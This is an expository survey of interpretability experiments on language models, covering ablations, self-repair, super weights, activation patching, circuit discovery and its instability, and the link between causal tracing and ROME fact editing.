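Suppose a correct token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that *S*/*S′* = 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been restored, although no other part of the model has replaced it. This apparent repair can't change which token ranks first, because the smaller divisor scales all the scores by the same factor.

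Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They traced another part of the compensation to individual MLP neurons that had been opposing the head's effect and did so less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect, but the neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined, so that head had no fixed backup neuron.

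Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may add a signal that suppresses the later ones. If the first head is removed, the signal never appears, so a later head does the job instead. Some heads fit this explanation. When Rushing and Nanda added such a head's output to its own input, its direct effect shrank, as if the job were already done. But informal observations suggest that heads that continue a repeated pattern of text don't have such replacements, which counts against the explanation.

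### One weight in seven billion

Despite self-repair, a small part of a language model can be indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero and compared the result with removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

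| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is an outgoing weight of a neuron in an early MLP block. The neuron's activation is already large, and multiplying it by the weight produces an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream. This "super activation" keeps the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent. The damaged model's predictions generally shifted towards very common words and punctuation.

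The last row of the table shows the model's scores after Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put the super activation back. By their figures, this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in some other way. The true recovery may be smaller, because two of the seven scores behind that average match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31 per cent.

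Yu and colleagues found super weights in other models too, but never more than six in any model they examined. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights Yu's team had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. How severe the damage looked depended on the test. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,024, but its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because a model can often still rank four answers when it can no longer write.

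Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five further models and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this doesn't follow, because they chose the weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had instead found super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and had already shown that removing thousands of very large weights is harmless. The five models may have super weights that a search by size misses. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration on a larger scale. In models that choose among many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, a very small number of experts are pivotal.

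### Looking for a language network

Removing a super weight damages almost all of a model's abilities. A more interesting finding would be a small group of units whose removal damages one ability and spares the rest. Neuroscientists look for such groups with a *localizer*, which compares responses to two kinds of stimuli. A localizer for language, for example, might compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find language-selective units in 18 language models. Ablating these units seriously impaired performance on language tasks.

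Later researchers have looked for finer divisions within language. In seven models, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units that respond most to each of 67 features of English syntax. Different sentences with the same feature activated the same units, and the models' performance on syntax depended on them. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) located key neurons for parts of speech in Llama-3. Removing those for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3 per cent of cases, while removing random neurons changed it in 4.5 per cent. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2 and 4.1 per cent.

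The approach has worked less well outside language. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests, removing units selected for demanding mental work harmed mathematical reasoning in some models but not in others. The same was true of units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested these two abilities in 16 models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind localizer compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, and the mathematics localizer compared hard sums with easy ones. The researchers set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and, for comparison, did the same with the bottom 1 per cent and with 15 random selections.

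Removing the top units did not cause significantly more damage than the comparison ablations on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units caused the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units hurt performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their stimuli were too few and too narrow. They could be right, and the models may still have specialised units. But without the comparisons, the same ablations would have looked like evidence that the localizer had found such units.

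### Necessary parts and responsible parts

Unplugging Marr's cash register stops it from adding, but the plug doesn't do the addition. Language models also contain parts that are necessary for a computation but don't perform it. Because the super activation has the same value for every prompt, it is probably necessary for the answer "Paris" but not the reason the answer is "Paris" rather than "Warsaw".

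A part can also be responsible without being necessary. In the Hydra experiments, the ablated layer had supplied much of the intact model's push towards the answer, but removing it reduced the total push only a little. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part is the original layer or the parts that compensate for it. The original layer better explains an answer the intact model gave, because the later attention layer's extra push appeared only after the ablation. Predicting what the model will do after an engineer deletes the original layer requires knowing about both that layer and the parts that compensate for it.

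Three controls help to distinguish a part that does a particular job from one that the network needs in order to work at all. The simplest is to remove random units instead. The comparison is fair only if the random units come from the same layers as the part being tested, because Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more harm than ablations in later ones in all three of their networks. Passing this test isn't enough to show that a part is responsible for a particular job. The super weight passes easily, since removing 7,000 other large weights together did far less harm than removing it alone.

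Testing the damaged network on other tasks is more informative. When Llama-7B lost its super weight, accuracy fell on all seven tests, which shows that the weight does not serve just one ability. It would be useful to know whether removing the verb neurons in Llama-3 also impairs its handling of nouns. If removing one group of neurons harms the first of two tasks more than the second, and removing another group harms the second more than the first, the result is a double dissociation. This argument has the same weaknesses here as in studies of brain lesions.

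The size of the removed set also matters. If the set is too small, redundant parts hide its role, and if it is too large, every task fails, so all of them look equally dependent on it. Researchers can remove gradually larger sets and compare the damage at each size with the damage from removing random sets of the same size. If a group is specialised, there should be a range of sizes at which removal harms its own task but not the others.

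If removing a part damages a network, changing that part may damage it too. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on science questions but let only its largest weights change, treating these as its super weights. Accuracy fell from 60.7 per cent to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues never found more than six super weights in a model, so most of the weights trained here were simply large.

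### What a removal can establish

An ablation can show, at most, how much worse a model does on particular inputs when the values of particular parts are replaced, and that replacing the values of comparable sets of parts doesn't have the same effect. Like a brain lesion, it doesn't show whether the parts store the information or only pass it on. Finding no effect shows less, because redundancy or self-repair can make up for the loss of a part that contributes a great deal to the intact model.

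A claim about the effect of removing a unit should state what value replaced its activation, because that choice can change the result. In their networks trained on small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that using the unit's average did more damage than using zero, although the average is supposed to be gentler. This is probably because these networks replace negative activations with zero, so zero is an ordinary value. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

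In language models, zero tends to be the more disruptive replacement. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and measured how often the final divisor shrank on the tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 100 per cent of these tokens when they used zero, 98.75 per cent with the average and 90.66 per cent with a value from other text. The choice of replacement can reverse a finding. In the earlier example, a head added 0.5 to a score of 15. If zeroing the head makes *S*/*S′* equal to 1.05, the score rises by 0.75 − 0.525, or about 0.2, so a helpful head looks harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw this happen when they zeroed a last-layer head.

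The same problem may explain part of what Jamaa and colleagues found, since they also replaced values with zero. Zeroing a unit that doesn't distinguish hard sums from easy ones can still remove a large, steady value that later layers rely on. Substituting values from other prompts avoids this, but those values vary, so McGrath and colleagues needed several for each prompt to get a stable average. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero or holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation, so that a change in the score reflects what the model's parts do rather than the size of the vector.

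## Experiments that swap activations and search for circuits

Activation patching can be more informative than ablation because the experimenter chooses how the two prompts differ. A series of these swaps can trace an answer back through the network to the words it came from.

### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), the best-known search of this kind, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name by about 3.6 on average, and the right name scored higher on over 99 per cent of prompts.

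Their comparison prompts used the same sentences with three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave an apple to". No name appears twice here, so nothing marks one of them as the answer. Wang and colleagues swapped in activations from these prompts along one path at a time, changing only what one head sends to another part of the model. They started at the output and worked backwards (layers count from 0):

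1. They first looked for heads that affect the margin directly. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two heads in layers 10 and 11 do the opposite and lower Mary's score.
2. They then looked for whatever makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that steers them away from the name that appears twice.
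3. Those four heads depend on earlier ones that detect the repetition. Three heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Four more, known as induction heads, detect it less directly, using information from two heads that attend to the preceding word.

Together these heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the comparison prompts, and left the MLP blocks running. The circuit's 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, kept 87 per cent of the margin. Eight of the 26 are "backup" name movers. When the researchers removed the three main name movers, these eight took over the copying and the margin fell by only about 5 per cent, an early example of self-repair.

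A simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's margin. But when the name movers are removed, the full model can still do the task, while the simpler circuit can't. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model has a similar effect. Even the 26-head circuit failed this test for some sets of heads that a targeted search found.

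### Automating the search

ACDC, an automated method by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the model's output through the connections between components. It replaces each connection's signal with its value from a comparison prompt, and removes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a span of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

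ACDC needs a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of each swap from a gradient. If *a* is the normal signal, *a′* the signal from the comparison prompt and *m* the margin, the estimate is

(*a′* − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*.

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every connection. The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly, so a refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Both versions keep the connections with the highest scores, but because they score each connection separately, they may keep a connection that is useless without another they left out.

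### A direction that imitates another

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn a single direction along which to swap activations. To swap along a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter measures how far each run's activation extends along *v*, then adds the first run's value minus the second's, times *v*, to the second run's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can succeed even if the network never uses the direction.

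Their simplest example is a network with one input, *x*, and three hidden units.

| Unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 | Disconnected: follows the input but cannot affect the output |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Dormant: could affect the output but is never active |
| 3 | *x* | 1 | Carries the input to the output |

The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from unit 3. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on *x* = 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and then swaps in activations from a run on *x* = 5. Swapping unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should.

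Suppose she swaps along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the swap divides this difference equally between the two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly because it activates the dormant unit. Swapping the full activations of both units would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

Real MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task and found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed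 that the model uses that one. So the method can find the right direction, but a successful swap isn't enough to show that it has.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would accept. They also argued that the cases seen in practice are artefacts of how Makelov's team trained and tested the directions.

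The three-unit network shows why the definition is debatable. Swapping along unit 1 minus unit 2 gives (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output by 4, to −3. Swapping along the other direction raises it by 4. One could say that the two units contain no working pathway, or that they contain two pathways that cancel. Makelov and colleagues recognise that these descriptions are equivalent but find the second implausible, because it would imply such pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. The first also seems more useful for explaining the intact network, because unit 2 is always zero there.

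Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied why swapping a learned direction often changes a model's answer more than swapping the entire state that contains it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-unit network, the two directions and unit 3 contribute 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

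For a linear output with weights *w* and a difference Δ between the two states, swapping everything changes the output by *w* · Δ. The largest change from swapping a single direction is

(|*w*||Δ| + *w* · Δ)/2.

In the example, *w* is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so swapping everything adds 4 to the output, but swapping only the single direction with the largest effect adds about 8.3. Training that keeps rewarding larger effects would select this direction over unit 3, even though swapping it pushes the output well past the correct answer of 5.

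The same thing happens in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews and found that a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the network's own effect instead of producing ever larger ones. With the original objective, DAS also had effects at places in the network where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

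These results support Wu and colleagues' view that training is partly responsible. They also support the warning that prompted the dispute, since a large effect alone is poor evidence that a model uses a direction. A normal-sized effect isn't enough either. In the three-unit network, swapping along the misleading direction changes the output by exactly as much as swapping the whole state, and only swapping units 1 and 2 in full reveals the problem.

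### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Searches over heads and connections avoid this illusion but don't always return the same circuit. Makou and colleagues measured how much the circuits differ and whether the differences matter. In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the model's training data. A fifth mixed the bands. The task is the same in every condition, so different circuits need not mean different mechanisms.

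They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. When they removed a circuit's connections from the model, accuracy fell to 0.44 per cent or less. In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

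| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly but reliably more than circuits from different bands, in the statistical sense. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger. Yet each circuit worked almost as well on the other conditions as on its own. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. A researcher who looked only at the connections might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

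One exception is not visible in the averages. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones, so not every circuit could replace every other. The difference probably arises because the larger rare-word circuits contain much of what the others use.

Connections that appeared in all five conditions made a poor circuit by themselves, retaining only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. ACDC therefore seems to select among alternative routes, so a connection can be useful in most circuits without being necessary to any.

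Makou and colleagues also started from the core that all conditions share and added the connections they describe as unique to one band. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 on the others. But the first gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, as it does in the other four models. This suggests that they added every remaining connection in the circuit, including many that other bands share. If so, the test repeats the comparison in the table and doesn't separately show that the unique connections are general-purpose.

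Another test swapped the whole residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time. But in three of the five models the swap was at the last layer, where the state largely determines the answer however the model reached it. Success there gives little evidence about whether the mechanisms are the same.

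Many researchers test a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections intact, including those the search rejected, which can make the circuit look more complete than it is. Under this looser test, the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so a core that did little by itself could look nearly complete.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to use a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and passed an ablation test in which removing attention heads harmed only copying and removing MLP blocks harmed only the memorised answers. This is a double dissociation between tasks designed to need different operations.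 Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9 per cent and were interchangeable. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1 per cent, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure is therefore unlikely to miss two clearly separate mechanisms, but this control doesn't test subtler differences in a pretrained model.

The main finding also held when they repeated the experiment with 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, again varying how common the words were. But rare words did not have larger circuits this time.

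### Circuits that could not replace each other

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven settings that two competent analysts could defensibly choose differently when using the same tool on the same model, including the type of ablation, the comparison prompts and the method for setting the circuit's size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

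Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. A pair of circuits led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

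The circuits also succeeded on different prompts. Mahale measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the search does not merely sample from a set of interchangeable circuits.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, suspected that a single task can involve several mechanisms, and first showed that a circuit search can miss this. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single search on a mixture of the two tasks produced a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness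 therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

They then made variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of word, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They tested 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
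| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

For the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

### Tasks, methods and tests

The choice of task explains much of the difference between the results of Rai and colleagues and those of Makou and colleagues. Both studied copying, and both found that circuits transfer well. Rai's team used the same search method, EAP-IG, for copying and for IOI, so the method alone can't explain why copying circuits transferred in all nine pairs and IOI circuits in only three of 21. The results also depend on what the researchers varied. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the sentence's structure unchanged, while adding a third person or moving the object from first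 place to eighth may require additional steps.

Rai and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they counted a transfer as a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded the variation they expected from the choice of test prompts. Makou's 1.4B circuits, which worked much better in one direction than in the other, would probably count as one-way transfers under a similar rule. One-way failures don't always indicate separate mechanisms, since a circuit for a hard variant may include everything an easier variant needs. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

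To find such differences without knowing the variants in advance, Rai's team grouped prompts by their highest-scoring connections, then searched for a circuit for each group. The grouping mostly separated the variants in those seven pairs. For other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct from each other than circuits from random groups.

The conflict with Mahale comes largely from circuit size and the test of agreement. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit with 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent with one that has 10,000. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47 per cent of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 per cent. The median overlap of 4 per cent is therefore close to the limit set by size alone. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5 per cent of the time instead of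 73.2 per cent. That rate is lower than for random circuits of the same sizes, but it would still matter to someone relying on the statement.

Many of the smallest circuits also didn't work. Their accuracy ranged from 51 per cent, about what guessing between two names would achieve, to 95 per cent, and a circuit with chance-level accuracy is not a rival explanation of how the model finds the answer. The search method may be partly responsible. Mahale's circuits came from EAP-IG and related methods, and Makou and colleagues found that in the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's retained only 2 to 15 per cent accuracy.

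Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits, which can't be dismissed in the same way. But kappa measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes, which is a harder test than whether they have similar accuracy. If two circuits are each right on a random 90 per cent of prompts, they agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9² + 0.1²) and kappa is 0.

Makou's circuits might do no better on this test. At their average accuracies of 88 to 96 per cent, two of them would agree by chance on about 79 to 92 per cent of prompts, and Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 per cent. The same set of circuits could be equally good at copying, as Makou and colleagues found, and still fail on different prompts, as Mahale found. Circuits that make different mistakes may use different algorithms, or may carry out the same one with different connections missing.

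### What certified circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address one source of instability, the choice of example prompts or images. Hadad and colleagues' certificates cover small changes to the input of a fixed circuit. These new ones cover changes to the set of examples from which a search derives the circuit. The method works with any search algorithm:

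1. Delete each example at random with probability *p*, and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000, and record how often each component or connection appears in the result.
3. Keep those that appear in more than a share τ of runs, such as 95 per cent. Certify as excluded those that are absent from more than the same share. Abstain on the rest, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

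To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose someone changes *r* examples. With probability *pʳ*, the random deletions remove all of the changed examples, and the search then sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore alter how often a component appears by at most 1 − *pʳ*. A component that appeared in more than τ of the runs will still appear in more than half, provided that

*r* ≤ ln(1.5 − τ)/ln *p*.

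With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings used for images, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. To cover 59 changed examples at the same τ, each run would have to delete about 99 per cent of the examples, which requires a large set. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence rather than certainty, because the method estimates the frequencies from a sample of runs.

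Anani and colleagues promise that a certified decision stays the same, but their formula guarantees only that the majority won't reverse. A new analysis could still return a different circuit. Suppose the search includes a component in every run unless one particular new example is present. If someone adds that example, the component appears only in the 60 per cent of runs that delete it. This is still a majority, but it is below 95 per cent, so the method would now abstain.

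On three GPT-2 small tasks, including IOI, the certified circuits matched the 100 per cent accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. In an image classifier, they were 95 per cent accurate, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits and 78 per cent for the full network. These image scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100 per cent on crocodiles.

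A stable circuit also need not be unique or complete. When two parts are redundant, a search may keep the same one in every run, and the method certifies that part even though the other would work equally well. If the search keeps each of them in about half the runs, the method abstains on both, and the certified circuit may no longer produce the answer. The certificate applies only to one search method with fixed settings, so two of Mahale's analysts could each certify a circuit and still disagree about which layers are responsible.

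## Experiments that edit or erase stored knowledge

Changing a weight affects every later run of a model, whereas swapping an activation affects only one. Researchers who want to correct an outdated fact or delete someone's phone number therefore edit weights, and many first try to find the weights that store that information. If they have found the right place, edits there should work better than edits elsewhere.

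### Tracing one fact

Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known methods of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal Tracing looks for a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
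2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noised run, but restore the saved activation at one position and layer.

The tracing effect of that position and layer is

*p*(Seattle | noised prompt, activation restored) − *p*(Seattle | noised prompt).

For example, if restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.30, its effect would be 0.299, or about 32 per cent of the drop caused by the noise.

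This is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. In practice, experimenters restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example and five in the main experiments of Hase and colleagues. A peak at layer 6 therefore reflects the effect of restoring a group of layers centred on layer 6.

Averaged over many facts, MLP blocks had their largest effects in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to edit these blocks. But tracing measures what a block's output carries on one run, and the block computes that output from a vector that earlier layers have already contributed to. Tracing alone therefore doesn't show that the block's own weights store the fact.

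### Rewriting it with ROME

ROME treats an MLP block as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key *k* is the list of the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle". The block's output is *Wk*, where *W* is the matrix of outgoing weights. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for an output *v** that would make the rest of the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

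*W′* = *W* + (*v** − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v**. The matrix *C* records how neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text, and using it helps limit the edit's effect on other keys. The edit is called rank-one because it moves every neuron's outgoing weights along the same direction, by different amounts.

Another subject with key *k′* receives the fraction (*k′*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)/(*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) of the change. Suppose there are three neurons, *C* is the identity matrix (which leaves every key as it is) and *k* is (2, 1, 0). A subject with key (0, 0, 3) is unaffected, but one with key (1, 1, 1) receives 3/5 of the change. Overlap between keys limits how precisely one can edit a single fact, just as overlap between feature directions causes interference.

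Researchers test such edits on CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false answer to insert. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 90 per cent. Two further scores measure whether the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and whether it keeps its old answers for similar subjects. For instance, after an edit that changes which country the model places Paris in, it should still place Marseille in France.

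### 652 facts in GPT-J

ROME worked well, which seemed to support the tracing that had guided it, but Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only through averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

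At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing finds the right place to edit, the correlation should be positive, because ROME should do better on facts with a larger tracing effect at the layer it edits.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the results from nine layers and calculated how much of the variation in rewrite score each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent and the tracing effect 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so the tracing effect explained almost nothing beyond what the choice of layer already did.

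ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The last layer was bound to score lower because ROME's edit targets the subject's position in the prompt, and after the last layer no attention head remains to carry the change to the position where the model answers. This one layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent.

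However, the lack of a relationship doesn't depend on ROME's high scores. Hase and colleagues found much the same when they used the scores for rewording and for similar subjects, a second dataset, or GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. They also tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) of one or five layers. All these tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

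### Making the edit resemble the tracing

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried edits closer to what Causal Tracing does. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is Spain.

| Type of edit | Prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
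| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Restore the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

A relationship between the tracing effect and editing success reappeared with Fact Forcing, which uses the same noisy input and has the same goal as the tracing. When the researchers edited by fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3 per cent more of the variation in success than the layer alone, compared with at most about 1.5 per cent more for the other types of edit. Fact Amplification has the same goal without the noise and showed no such gain, so the noise seems to be responsible for the relationship. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer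 by tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Suppose "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 6 points, with 1 point from layer 3, 1 from layer 6 and 4 from layer 17. An edit that adds 10 points to "Paris" in any layer puts it ahead by 4. Even if tracing correctly identified layer 17 as the largest contributor, that result would not help predict whether the edit works. It would help predict the effect of removing a layer's contribution, since the lead would fall to 2 without layer 17 and to 5 without layer 6.

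Swapping layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters. ROME may avoid this problem because it searches, for each layer it edits, for an output that the later layers will turn into the desired answer.

In Fact Erasure, the edit only has to make "Spain" less likely. It can do that without finding the stored fact, by adding a signal against "Spain" while leaving the original contributions in place. The result is more surprising here because erasing a fact seems to require finding it.

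### Personal data in known weights

Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer has a specified piece of knowledge. Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion like Hase's in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that successful unlearning did not depend causally on targeting the weights that localization methods select.

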